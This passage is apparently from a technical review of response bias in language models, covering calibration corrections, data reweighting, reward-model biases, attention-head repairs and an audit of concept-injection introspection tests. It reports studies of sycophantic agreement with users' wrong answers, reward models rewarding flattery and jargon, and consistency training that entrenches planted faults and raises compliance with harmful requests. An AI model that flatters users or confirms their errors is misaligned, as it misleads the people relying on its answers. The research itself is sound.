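| Questions with a line of context (yes/no) | Base | 65.9% | +6.6 | +6.0 | +6.6 |
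| | Instruction-tuned | 75.0% | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.5 |
| MMLU social science (four options) | Base | 69.7% | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 72.6% | −1.0 | +0.5 | +0.3 |

On bAbI, the base model reached 87.9% after RBCorr and the tuned model 88.7%. They were almost 28 points apart before the correction, so nearly all of that gap came from the base model's bias toward certain answers rather than from poorer reading. Tuned models have less to gain from the correction, and across the ten datasets, RBCorr's effect on the tuned Llama ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 5.8.

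Correcting a bias that is hardly there can reduce accuracy, as the four-option questions show. On social science questions, the base model's answers were already close to evenly spread, with a distance of 0.04. The empty-question method raised the distance to 0.39 and lowered accuracy by 14.0 points.

RBCorr needs relatively few labelled questions. Bhatt and Ivanova tried calibration sets of 20 to 1,000 questions, drawing 100 random sets of each size, and found that 100 questions generally gave stable results. If log-odds have a standard deviation of 2 across questions, the standard error of their average is about 0.2 with 100 questions and 0.45 with 20.

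The methods also differ in cost. For a test of 1,000 four-option questions, they need:

| Method | Prompts to run | Labelled questions | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty question, three versions | 1,003 | 0 | The model treats the empty text as neutral |
| All option orders | 24,000 | 0 | Belief in an option doesn't depend on the order |
| Rotations only | 4,000 | 0 | The same |
| PriDe, 5% of questions | 1,150 | 0 | The pull is also similar across questions |
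| Batch mean | 1,000 | 0 | The batch is balanced |
| RBCorr | 1,000 | 100 | The pull is similar across questions |

### Corrections rarely carry over

Bhatt and Ivanova tested whether a correction can be estimated once and reused by applying the means from one set-up to another that differed only in the question set, the model or the prompt. They used 500 calibration questions and made the task fairly easy by exchanging means only between models of the same family and between question sets with the same number of options. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the bias reduction and the accuracy gain from the target's own correction.

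| What changed | Pairs tested | Successful | Average change in accuracy, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | 912 | 21.9% | +1.3 points |
| Model | 1,008 | 10.4% | −0.1 points |
| Prompt | 624 | 10.4% | 0.0 points |

The success rates may be slightly too low, because when a model's own correction barely improves accuracy, whether a borrowed one keeps 80% of the gain can depend on chance. But the averages support the same conclusion, since corrections borrowed from another model or prompt didn't improve accuracy and slightly increased bias.

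PriDe's priors carried over better, but between more similar tests. All of them used four-option exam questions in the same format, and the model stayed the same. Arithmetic questions and questions about people moving between rooms differ much more, even if both ask for Yes or No. A single offset published for a model is therefore of little use, and a tester should estimate the correction again after any change of model, prompt or type of question.

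### When most calibration questions have the same answer

Mean-based corrections fail most seriously when the calibration set is unbalanced. If the correct answer to most of its questions is No, a good model gives those questions negative log-odds because of the evidence. Subtracting the average then removes some of that evidence along with the bias.

Take a model with an offset of −1.0, and suppose that its evidence averages +2.0 on questions whose correct answer is Yes and −2.0 on the others. The mean log-odds are then +1.0 for the first group and −3.0 for the second. Two further questions have weaker evidence. One is truly No, with evidence of −1.0 and log-odds of −2.0, and the other is truly Yes, with evidence of +1.0 and log-odds of 0.0. The make-up of the calibration set determines what happens to them:

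| Calibration set (truly Yes / truly No) | Mean log-odds | Weak No after correction | Weak Yes after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | −1.0 | −1.0 (No) | +1.0 (Yes) |
| 10 / 90 | −2.6 | +0.6 (Yes) | +2.6 (Yes) |
| 90 / 10 | +0.6 | −2.6 (No) | −0.6 (No) |

The correction recovers the evidence only when the question set is balanced. When the answer to 90% of the questions is No, the correction turns a lean of 1.0 towards No into a lean of 1.6 towards Yes. The error is larger for better models, because they separate the Yes and No questions more widely, which puts more evidence into the unbalanced average.

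If the calibration questions have labels, the tester can fix this by computing separate means for the truly Yes and truly No questions and averaging the two. With the 10/90 set, this gives ½ × (+1.0 − 3.0) = −1.0, the correct offset. The mean from ten questions is less precise, but it isn't distorted.

Without labels, the tester can't make this adjustment, and the batch method is unreliable when one answer is rare, as in screening for a disease or a fault. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) presents another label-free correction. It gives its main limitation as the assumption that all answers are equally common, and notes that earlier methods also make this assumption.

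### What a constant cannot fix

Subtracting a constant only moves the cutoff, so it can't help a model that gives true and false statements the same log-odds on average.

A constant correction also can't remove a bias that is present in only some questions. Suppose the word "not" lowers the log-odds of Yes by 1.5 and appears in half of a balanced calibration set, equally often with each correct answer. The average offset is −0.75, so the correction adds 0.75 to the log-odds for every question. Questions with "not" are still biased towards No by 0.75, and questions without it, which had no bias before, are now biased towards Yes by 0.75. The average bias measured over the whole set may be close to zero even though every question is biased.

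The same happens when a bias depends on whether the model can answer the question. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, leaned towards No on the HotpotQA questions it could not answer but not on those it could. Correcting for the average bias would push its answers towards Yes on the questions it could answer and leave them leaning towards No on the rest.

A correction can estimate the bias separately for each question. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) describes such a correction for the bias towards options that many people would choose. It uses a small labelled set to learn how strong the bias is likely to be for a given question, then lowers the probabilities of popular options accordingly. This requires knowing which feature causes the bias and measuring that feature in every question.

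Even a flexible formula can't account for why a probability is low if it uses only the probabilities. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) describes CalibraEval, which learns a function from observed to corrected probabilities instead of subtracting one number. But two questions with the same probabilities still get the same correction, even if one has a low P(Yes) because of the word "not" and the other because of good evidence.

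Verdict attachment, the pull towards affirming or rejecting, remains after averaging over letters and orders. Correcting with a balanced mean removes it only together with the pull of the word "yes" or "no". If the two pulls cancel in a model's yes/no answers, the correction changes nothing, and the attachment appears in full when the tester switches to balanced letters. For moral questions, the calibration set has to consist of pairs of true opposites.

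*TriCalRAG* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) gives a practical example of constant corrections failing. Two models judged whether short extracts from computer logs showed an anomaly, and half of the extracts did. Testing each model on four collections of logs with three kinds of prompt gave 24 set-ups. In 11 of them, the model called fewer than 15% or more than 85% of the extracts anomalous. The empty-question method reduced the number of such set-ups to 10, and batch means raised it to 12.

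The batch method should have worked well here because the batches were balanced. A skewed distribution of log-odds may explain the result. If nine questions have log-odds of +0.5 and one has −4.5, the average is already zero, so subtracting it still leaves nine Yes answers out of ten. Choosing the cutoff that gives the best accuracy on labelled questions avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the average.

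Showing the model three similar extracts with their correct labels worked much better. None of the eight set-ups with such examples was extreme before correction, but the empty-question method made two of them extreme. Because the examples differ for each question, they can add evidence, which a constant correction does not.

### When log probabilities are unavailable

These corrections need the log probability of each answer, which many commercial services don't provide. *MORABLES* (2025) names Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 as examples. A tester can estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times at a temperature of 1, as Zheng and colleagues did with 100 answers per prompt from GPT-3.5. A common estimate is:

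log-odds ≈ ln((number of Yes + 0.5) / (number of No + 0.5))

Adding one half to each count keeps the estimated log-odds finite when one answer never occurs. With 90 Yes and 10 No answers, the estimate is 2.2, with a standard error of about 0.3. With 100 Yes and 0 No, it is 5.3, but the true value could be far higher. Sampling therefore gives adequate estimates for close questions but not for one-sided ones, which is a problem for methods that average log-odds over all questions. A simpler method is to record the share of Yes answers and use labelled questions to choose a better cutoff than 50%.

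If a model reasons before it answers, the tester has to make it reason again for each new answer. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) points out that token probabilities depend on the particular reasoning written before them. They can be close to 0 or 1 even if another attempt would have reached the opposite answer.

Rotating the order of the options also works without probabilities, if the tester takes a majority vote over the answers. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, tried this with GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open models on MMLU and a set of school science questions. When the models answered MMLU questions without reasoning first, GPT-4.1 mini changed its choice at least once across the rotations on 20% of the questions, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 55%. Voting over the rotations, with reasoning before each answer, gave the highest accuracy in seven of the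 eight combinations of model and test.

A vote can hide how unstable the individual answers are, so the tester should also report how often those answers changed with the order of the options. Reasoning raised Llama's accuracy on MMLU by 6.5 points and made its accuracy almost the same for every position of the correct answer, but its choice still changed on 53% of questions when the options were reordered.

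Hanna and Feng also had the models score each option on its own from 0 to 100, which removes the order. But the models often gave several options the same score. On 5% to 21% of MMLU questions, depending on the model, the tie-breaking rule decided whether the answer was correct. The models also couldn't properly judge an option such as "all of the above" without seeing the others.

For two-way judgements, the tester can vary the labels as well as the order. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) describes four versions of a question such as which of two texts is more emotional, with the labels swapped or not and the order reversed or not. For a yes/no question, the equivalent is the set of eight lettered forms from the crossed design, which also includes the opposite question. The tester records the side that most forms support and counts a tie as undecided. If a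 model always picks B or always affirms, every question ends in a four-to-four tie. The vote then removes the bias but leaves no answers, so the tester needs repeated sampling or numerical ratings to find out whether the model distinguishes between the questions at all.

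## Correcting the training data or the model

Adjusting the answer probabilities by a constant can't remove a shortcut that depends on something in the question, and it doesn't help people who chat with the model in ordinary text, where nobody applies the adjustment. In those cases a developer has to change the examples the model learns from, the human preferences that guide its later training, or particular components of the finished network. The first two require retraining, and the third requires access to the weights, so someone who uses a model through a company's interface can usually only correct its answers.

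### Breaking the link in the data

Developers can remove the correlation behind a shortcut in several ways. The simplest is to vary the form of the examples within each label when first building the dataset. For example, a yes/no training set can include questions in both plain and negated form, with Yes and No correct equally often in each. If the data already exists, developers can add counterexamples, such as sentences that contain "never" but still follow from the sentence before.

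Reweighting can remove a correlation between a word and a label without new examples, by giving more weight to the rare examples that go against it. In the MultiNLI data that Ravuru and Srivastava examined, the odds of finding a negation word were 0.46 in contradictions and 0.16 in other pairs. If each non-contradiction pair with a negation word counted 2.86 times, the odds would be equal and negation words would no longer predict the contradiction label.

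Very rare exceptions need much larger weights. If a cue fails in only 1% of examples, each exception must count 11 times for the exceptions together to make up 10% of the weighted data. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simplified calculation, this weighting would raise the rate at which a network learns the true rule from 0.09 to 0.40. But weighting adds no new exceptions, and a large model may memorise the few there are.

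Reweighting may also leave the shortcut inside the model. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) cites earlier findings that such methods mostly improve the last layer, which turns the network's internal representation of a text into a label. They change the representation little, and can even strengthen the shortcut in it.

### Mixing common and rare examples

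Interpolated learning, the method that Korakakis and colleagues propose, is meant to change the representation as well. It has four steps:

1. Train a small model on the same data. Small models rely heavily on shortcuts, so the examples it gets wrong count as rare and those it gets right count as common.
2. For each common example, pick a random rare example with the same label.
3. Mix their representations, with the common example always making up at least half.
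4. Train the main model to predict the shared label from the mixture. Rare examples stay as they are.

The mixture is a weighted average:

z = (1 − λ) × representation of common example + λ × representation of rare example

where λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. Suppose one number in the representation records how many words two sentences share, and that it is +1 for a common example and −1 for a rare one. With λ = 0.25, the mixture has 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5, so the cue is half as strong. A feature that is +1 in both examples, because it reflects why the second sentence follows from the first, stays at +1.

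Korakakis and colleagues tested this with BERT on three tasks that compare two pieces of text. The average accuracies were:

| Test data | Ordinary training | GroupDRO | Interpolated learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 87.8% | 87.1% | 87.4% |
| Chosen so that the shortcut misleads | 50.7% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| Stress tests | 63.1% | 64.7% | 68.9% |

GroupDRO was the strongest of the earlier methods overall, but it requires knowing in advance which training examples are rare. Interpolated learning did better without that information and lost only 0.4 points on ordinary data, but it did not eliminate the shortcuts. For recognising questions with the same meaning, accuracy on misleading examples rose from 33.8% to 56.9%, which is still poor for a choice between two answers.

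The method also helped larger models, up to a T5 model with 3 billion parameters, but all of them were classifiers trained for specific tasks. These results don't show how well the method would reduce a chatbot's bias towards answering "No".

Its first step could fail if the cue is almost perfect, because the small model would then make few mistakes and find few rare examples. Singh (2026) raises this problem in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, for a related method that retrains on a first model's errors. Singh also proposes predicting whether a repair will help by measuring how closely the internal direction for the cue lines up with the direction for the task. A repair that penalised this overlap improved accuracy when the overlap was substantial and did little when it was near zero. The evidence is tentative because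 Singh used two models with about a billion parameters and one random seed, and all four reported gains are exactly 10.0 percentage points.

### Spurious cues in post-training

Models may pick up a shortcut more easily in some kinds of post-training than in others. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce good replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) also uses good and bad replies, but they don't have to come in pairs.

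Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues compared the three on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025). They built nine training sets and planted a cue in either 10% or 90% of the examples. In one set of questions about documents, only the good answers contained an irrelevant date. In another set, made up of arithmetic problems, every correct answer was between 1 and 5.

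Supervised fine-tuning did better on most of the document questions, often scoring 40% to 48% against 30% to 34% for DPO and KTO. On arithmetic, DPO and KTO did better at both levels of the cue. Raising the cue level from 10% to 90% often made little difference, and some scores rose. The clearest drop came from a set of document questions in which the preferred reply was always "no answer". This is an extreme case of an uneven answer key, because the model can learn to give the same reply to every question.

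These scores are weak grounds for choosing a training method. Shuieh and colleagues had no version without the cue, so supervised fine-tuning may suit document questions better regardless of the cue. They also report that its scores on those questions, though higher, fell more sharply as the cue became more common. A developer who suspects a cue should therefore remove it from the data, whichever method they then use.

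### From a mild human preference to a strong one

Many developers also train a reward model, which scores replies and learns from people's choices between pairs of them. The chatbot then learns to write replies that score highly, so it can pick up the reward model's shortcuts. The usual formula is:

P(reply 1 is better) = σ(score of reply 1 − score of reply 2)

The difference between the scores is therefore the log-odds that people prefer the first reply.

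In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs of replies from the data used to train several popular reward models. When only one reply in a pair used technical jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time, a small imbalance of 0.18 in log-odds. When only one had a list or similar structure, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time, or 0.64 in log-odds.

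The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite replies so that the two versions in each pair differed mainly in one feature, such as the amount of jargon. For each of five features, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and four reward models scored the same pairs. On jargon, the models' scores went against the human majority more than half the time because they favored the version with more jargon far more often than people did. Across all five features, the average correlation between having more of the feature and winning the comparison was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the models.

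Some of this amplification comes from how people use the scores. If two replies are otherwise equal, a reward model that has learned the human proportions exactly gives the one with jargon an extra 0.18. People would choose that reply 54% of the time, but anyone who always takes the higher score would choose it every time. The training data may also overstate how much people like jargon, because in natural replies jargon can come with other qualities, such as detail. When the rewriting separated jargon from those qualities, people liked it less than the training data suggested.

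A strong preference isn't enough to establish a bias. With lists, for example, the models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people mostly did too, and the models and people disagreed on only about 15% of pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues added counterexamples to the reward model's training data to reduce its biases. They took pairs in which neither reply had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the worse reply, and trained the model to keep preferring the better one. The model's disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vague replies, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, while scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

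But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had not favoured these features more than people did, so the training overcorrected. This risk is predictable because the feature appears only in the losing reply in the new pairs, which makes it a spurious cue. Adding the feature to the winning reply in some pairs would weaken that cue.

### Attention heads that favour "No"

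When a developer knows which part of a network carries a bias, changing only that part may do less damage than retraining all of it. Yu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, looked for such parts among the attention heads. At each point in a text, a head draws information from the tokens so far, giving each one a weight so that the weights add up to 1.

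Their prompts told the model to answer "Yes or No" before asking the question. Let A(Yes) and A(No) be the weights a head gives to those two printed words. The head's negative attention score is:

score = sum over positions after the instruction of [A(Yes) + A(No)] × ln(A(No) / A(Yes))

The logarithm is positive when "No" gets more weight than "Yes". Multiplying it by the sum of the two weights makes the score small for heads that hardly attend to either word. At one position, a head with weights of 0.30 on "No" and 0.10 on "Yes" adds 0.40 × ln 3 = 0.44. A head with weights of 0.03 and 0.01 has the same ratio but adds only 0.04.

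Yu and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions about facts, mathematics and logic, and found the 100 highest-scoring heads for each subject. The subjects shared 74% to 80% of these heads. In Llama 3 8B, which has 1,024 heads, two random sets of 100 would share about 10. The heads therefore seem to respond to the printed "No" largely regardless of the question. A model's total score also correlated with its confidence in answering No, with coefficients from 0.36 to 0.63.

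Because "No" came after "Yes" in the prompt, some of these heads may favour the last option rather than the word "No". Reversing the order would distinguish between these two possibilities, as in the crossed design for answers.

To correct the heads, Yu and colleagues collected questions that a model could answer correctly in its own words, then asked it whether the correct answer was right. They kept the cases where it wrongly said No and trained up to 30 heads, one at a time, to produce Yes. The training changed only the parts that determine where a head attends. Because every training answer was Yes, they undid any change that raised the scores and stopped once the total fell to its level on questions the model already got right.

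They report better F1 scores in every case. F1 combines precision (how many of the Yes answers are correct) with recall (how many of the yes-questions the model gets right). However, their figures for Llama 3 8B also make it possible to work out how often it said Yes:

| Questions | Yes is correct | Yes before | Yes after | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (facts) | 47% | 40% | 47% | 87.1% → 87.7% |
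| MuSiQue (facts) | 52% | 34% | 43% | 72.0% → 75.7% |
| AR-LSAT (logic) | 51% | 28% | 42% | 51.3% → 51.8% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 51% | 29% | 80% | 53.7% → 54.5% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 51% | 47% | 83% | 56.3% → 54.9% |

The correction worked well on StrategyQA and partly on MuSiQue. On both mathematics sets, it left the model with a strong bias towards Yes, even though the model had little bias on MATH beforehand. The F1 scores don't show this, because always answering Yes scores 0.67 on a balanced set, about the same as the best corrected model on GSM8K.

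On the mathematics questions, Llama's evidence for right over wrong answers was close to zero, so a shift in offset could change most of its answers. The safeguards relied on factual questions, where the evidence was stronger. The tuning left Llama's ability to answer questions in its own words about the same.

These models date from 2024. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, partly by the same researchers, later found that the bias depends on whether a model knows the answer. A single adjustment to the model's attention heads would therefore have to work for questions with very different amounts of evidence.

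### Removing a direction from a reward model

Researchers can also remove a bias without further training. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this for position bias in five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. A reward model computes its score from a list of activations. The researchers averaged the activations for replies that chose the option in one position, such as C, and subtracted the average for replies that chose an option elsewhere. The difference is a direction that represents the position.

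They then removed whatever part of the activations lay along that direction:

new activations = h − (p · h) p

where h is the original list and p is the direction, scaled to length 1. If h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Everything at right angles to the direction stays the same. For four options, they removed the directions for all four positions.

The measure of position bias was the standard deviation, in percentage points, of a model's four accuracies with the correct answer placed at A, B, C and D in turn. A model without position bias would score close to zero.

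| Reward model | School mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 → 4.3 | 15.0 → 7.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 → 7.9 | 5.3 → 4.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 → 6.4 | 2.0 → 2.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 → 16.0 | 1.4 → 1.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 → 7.7 | 0.8 → 0.9 |

The impressive result for DeBERTa, an older model, did not carry over to the newer ones. Fein and colleagues suggest that smaller or differently trained models can store the same bias along several directions, so removing one set would leave the others. DeBERTa was also poor at judging answers before the correction, scoring 26.4% on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models on which guessing would give about 25%. Removing its position bias made its accuracy more even but did not enable it to recognise good answers.

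Agreement with the user was harder to remove because the same direction also carried useful information. On school mathematics, removing that direction increased how often AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred a user's wrong answer from 75.6% to 88.7%. On MMLU, the figure fell from 50.0% to 36.2%.

Models trained on data chosen to prevent a bias can end up with the opposite bias. DeBERTa favours long replies. The developers of the newer models chose training data to prevent this, and several of those models now penalise length instead. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred a correct answer to a wrong one 81.2% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56.2% when it was long. Removing the length direction raised the figure for long correct answers to 75.5% and left the figure for concise ones almost unchanged.

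### Why consistency is not a cure

If a model's answer changes with the order of the options, one remedy is to train it to give the same answer regardless of order. Consistency training does this by making the model's outputs or activations agree across different versions of a prompt, or by training the model on answers it selects from its own output. It needs few or no examples labeled with the correct answer.

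Training a model to answer consistently across versions of a question may make it consistently wrong. Training on different option orders can remove a preference for the last option, because that preference produces different answers in different orders. But if every version contains "not", and "not" lowers the log-odds of Yes, the versions will all produce the same wrong answer, and the model will learn to give it more reliably. A tendency to affirm whatever the question proposes would survive for the same reason if the training never included the opposite question.

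Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this risk on models with faults they had planted. One fault was a shortcut for rating the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They trained the model on 2,019 reviews in which every positive review mentioned the restaurant's ambiance and no negative review did. They then tested it on 4,279 reviews with the opposite pattern and counted how often it still followed the shortcut. Finally, they applied seven kinds of consistency training and tested the model again.

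Consistency training neither reliably reduced reliance on this shortcut nor systematically increased it. The five methods that train a model on its own answers changed reliance by less than 4 percentage points on average, and about half of the runs improved. Two other methods train the model to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as it does to one without it. Matching the internal activations increased reliance by 9.5 points on average, while matching the outputs reduced it by 13.2, but neither change was statistically significant.

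The warning is better supported for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Africa and Mani trained models on about 20 examples in which a user gave the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. The models then often confirmed wrong answers too. Consistency training reduced this sycophancy in only 25% of 174 runs. Matching activations increased it by 18.8 points on average, partly because the models' answers to the supposedly clean prompts were often already sycophantic.

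As a control, the researchers trained each model on its own single most likely reply, without comparing, scoring or revising answers, and sycophancy hardly changed (−0.7 points). When the model revised its draft before training, sycophancy rose by 7.8 points. So further training on a model's own words is not enough to cause the increase.

Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in the base Llama models but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned ones. Developers who use consistency training should therefore correct known faults first, and include versions of each question in which the suspected shortcut points to different answers.

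### Checks after a repair

Before any repair, the developer should set aside three groups of test questions: those in which the cue points to the right answer, those in which it points to the wrong one, and those without the cue. A successful repair raises accuracy on the misleading questions and narrows the differences in accuracy among the three groups. If accuracy on the misleading questions exceeds accuracy on the others, the model may have learned the opposite shortcut. The test should also include forms of the cue that were not in the repair data, because a model can learn to ignore "never" and still react to "nobody".

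For yes/no answers, the developer should report accuracy separately for yes-questions and no-questions in each subject. An average or an F1 score is not enough, as the mathematics results for Llama show. Repeating the crossed design then shows whether a weaker preference for one position or word has come with a stronger preference for another. Fein and colleagues cite evidence that correcting one bias at a time can shift it to a related feature.

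General ability and safety also need retesting. In Africa and Mani's study, the average score on a test of compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. None of the planted faults involved such requests, so testing only for the original fault would have missed the increase.

Training is partly random, so one repaired model is weak evidence that a method works. If the budget allows, the developer should repeat the repair with several random seeds. The developer should also train a control model on the same amount of ordinary data, to see how much of the change comes from extra training alone. The final tests should use the model size and settings that people will have.

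Repairing a model also means removing any old correction to its answer probabilities. RBCorr's offsets rarely carried over from one model to another, and a repaired model is a new model in this respect. If the repair changed the model's bias from −1.5 to zero in the log-odds of Yes over No, adding the old offset of 1.5 would bias it equally strongly towards Yes.

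## A worked audit: asking a model whether a thought was planted in it

Some experiments ask a model a yes/no question about its own internal state. If the model says Yes when researchers have altered its activations and No when they haven't, it may have detected the alteration, or the alteration may have made it more likely to say Yes to any question. Researchers have disputed one such result since late 2025, and much of the dispute is about response bias.

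### Planting the thought

The result comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), first published online in October 2025. The paper tests Claude models by concept injection, which means adding a vector (a list of numbers) that represents a concept to a model's activations. To get the vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations at one layer after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for many other words. Adding this vector during another conversation makes the model more likely to talk about bread.

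Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. He started adding the vector just before this question and continued until the end of the reply. A judge model counted a success only if the model replied coherently, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and identified the concept correctly.

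Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect a thought, so they probably make false reports less than 3% of the time.

Lindsey also tested for a bias towards Yes. Injecting the same vectors before unrelated questions that the model normally answers with No did not produce more Yes answers. In another version of the prompt, Lindsey told the model it could talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The model could then talk about bread without claiming to detect a thought, but it still reported one on 18% of 50 trials.

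A less specific question gave a more ambiguous result. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of Yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injected concept. Even without injection, answers to this question were much closer to an even split than answers to a factual control.

### Why a disturbed model might say Yes

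In the post *Introspection or confusion?* (2025), Victor Godet ran a simplified version of the test on a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model and on smaller Qwen and Llama models. Without an injection, the Mistral model always answered No when asked whether it detected a thought. With a strong enough injection, it sometimes answered Yes, but it also sometimes answered Yes when asked whether it believed that 1+1=3.

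Godet then plotted the log-odds of Yes against injection strength, and the curves for the two questions were similar. At a medium strength, the model said Yes to the question about the thought and No to the sum. A check that counts answers would have scored this as a success, despite the similar curves.

Godet's explanation is that the log-odds of Yes are about zero on average over a network's possible states. A model that firmly says No is far from this average, so a strong disturbance in almost any direction will bring it closer. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a disturbance removes 80% of every question's log-odds and scatters the results randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and the tester records the more probable answer:

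| Question | Log-odds before | Average log-odds after | Share of Yes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −4 | −0.8 | 21% |
| Does 1+1=3? | −12 | −2.4 | 1% |
| An unrelated question with a less certain No | −4 | −0.8 | 21% |
| An unrelated question with an equally certain Yes | +4 | +0.8 | 79% |

A tester who ran only the first two questions would find that the model reported a thought on 21% of trials and almost never accepted the false sum. The answers differ only because the questions started at different log-odds, although the result looks like introspection. Comparing the shifts is also misleading, because the log-odds moved by 9.6 for the sum and only 3.2 for the question about the thought.

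Injection could also work like the constant offset in the evidence-plus-offset model and push every question towards Yes by the same amount. Controls with suitable starting values separate these explanations:

| Effect of injection | Question about the thought, starting at −4 | Unrelated question, starting at −4 | Unrelated question, starting at +4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant push towards Yes | Rises | Rises equally | Rises equally |
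| Pull towards an even split | Rises | Rises equally | Falls equally |
| The model detects it | Rises | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |

A control question therefore needs the same starting log-odds as the test question, not just the same answer. To find controls, a tester can measure a large pool of unrelated questions without any injection and keep those whose log-odds are within about half a unit of the test question's. A pull towards an even split can't by itself take the average log-odds past zero, so if a model says Yes far more than half the time after an injection, something else must be contributing.

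Godet's results came from fairly small models, and a reader who repeated the test on Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters got mixed results. The curves moved together for some concepts and separated for others. For example, with the vector for "logic", the 27-billion-parameter model moved towards Yes on the question about the thought, while the control stayed below its starting value.

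### Removing the vector before the question

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) reduced the disturbance by removing the injected vector before they asked anything. They added it to the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only during the first part of a conversation, then asked about an injected thought. A language model stores intermediate results for text it has already processed and uses them when it processes later text, so the vector could affect the answer only through those stored results.

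With a plain description of the experiment, injection raised P(Yes) only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and included Lindsey's abstract. P(Yes) was now 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

In log-odds, these averages correspond to a rise of about 0.4 without the document and 4.4 with it. Filler text of the same length had only a minor effect, so the document's length doesn't explain the difference. A simple pull towards an even split doesn't easily explain it either, because the starting log-odds were fairly similar (−6.2 and −4.8).

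The researchers also asked four groups of control questions:

| Questions | Example | P(Yes) before injection | Largest change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 with a clear No | Can humans breathe underwater without equipment? | About 0% | Under 0.2 |
| 8 with a clear Yes | Is water composed of hydrogen and oxygen? | About 100% | Under 0.2 |
| 6 with no agreed answer | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | About 50% | 8.0 |
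| 4 that often confuse people | Do snakes have eyelids? | Unreliable | 25.8 |

The first two rows are weaker evidence than they look. A question that starts with a P(Yes) of 0.001% has log-odds of −11.5. Adding the full 4.4 raises them to −7.1, which is a P(Yes) of only 0.08%. Such a question would pass the test even if the injection affected it as much as it affected the question about the thought.

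The questions near 50% are better evidence against a constant push, which would have raised them to about 99%. But they can't detect a pull towards an even split, because they start there. The confusing questions are the most useful controls for detecting that pull, and in several conditions they moved more than the question about the thought. However, there were only four of them, and the researchers did not match them on starting log-odds.

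Random vectors of the same size hardly changed P(Yes), which counts against the idea that any disturbance would change it. However, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that two vectors of equal size can disrupt a model's processing by different amounts, so a random vector may disrupt it less than a meaningful one.

The best evidence against a pure pull toward an even split comes from a smaller replication on Qwen2.5-72B. With the same document, the model's accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over trials with and without an injection. Even if it never reported an injection when there was none, its average P(Yes) after an injection must have been at least 77%, well above 50%.

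The document had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B. It lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, so injection now reduced P(Yes) by about 24 percentage points. A pull towards an even split could produce this if the document had made the model say Yes by default. The method therefore gives convincing results with some models and prompts, but these may not carry over to others.

### Layers with and without a bias

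*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, March 2026) tested two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Neither model reported a thought when nothing was injected. When a concept was injected, Qwen's reporting rate ranged from 3.6% to 53.9%, depending on the layer.

They first asked 20 plain questions under injection, 750 times each. For most of the questions, under 1% of the answers were Yes, so injection did not cause a general bias towards Yes. Among the exceptions were two questions that Qwen had answered Yes to before the injection: whether it could remember previous conversations and whether household fires could destroy diamonds. Under injection, it answered Yes 54.0% and 51.5% of the time. Llama also answered Yes to the diamond question before the injection, but only 30.1% of the time under it.

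These changes are consistent with a disturbance that makes uncertain answers less stable. They are weak evidence of this because Lederman and Mahowald asked each question only once before the injection, and the models may already have been close to an even split.

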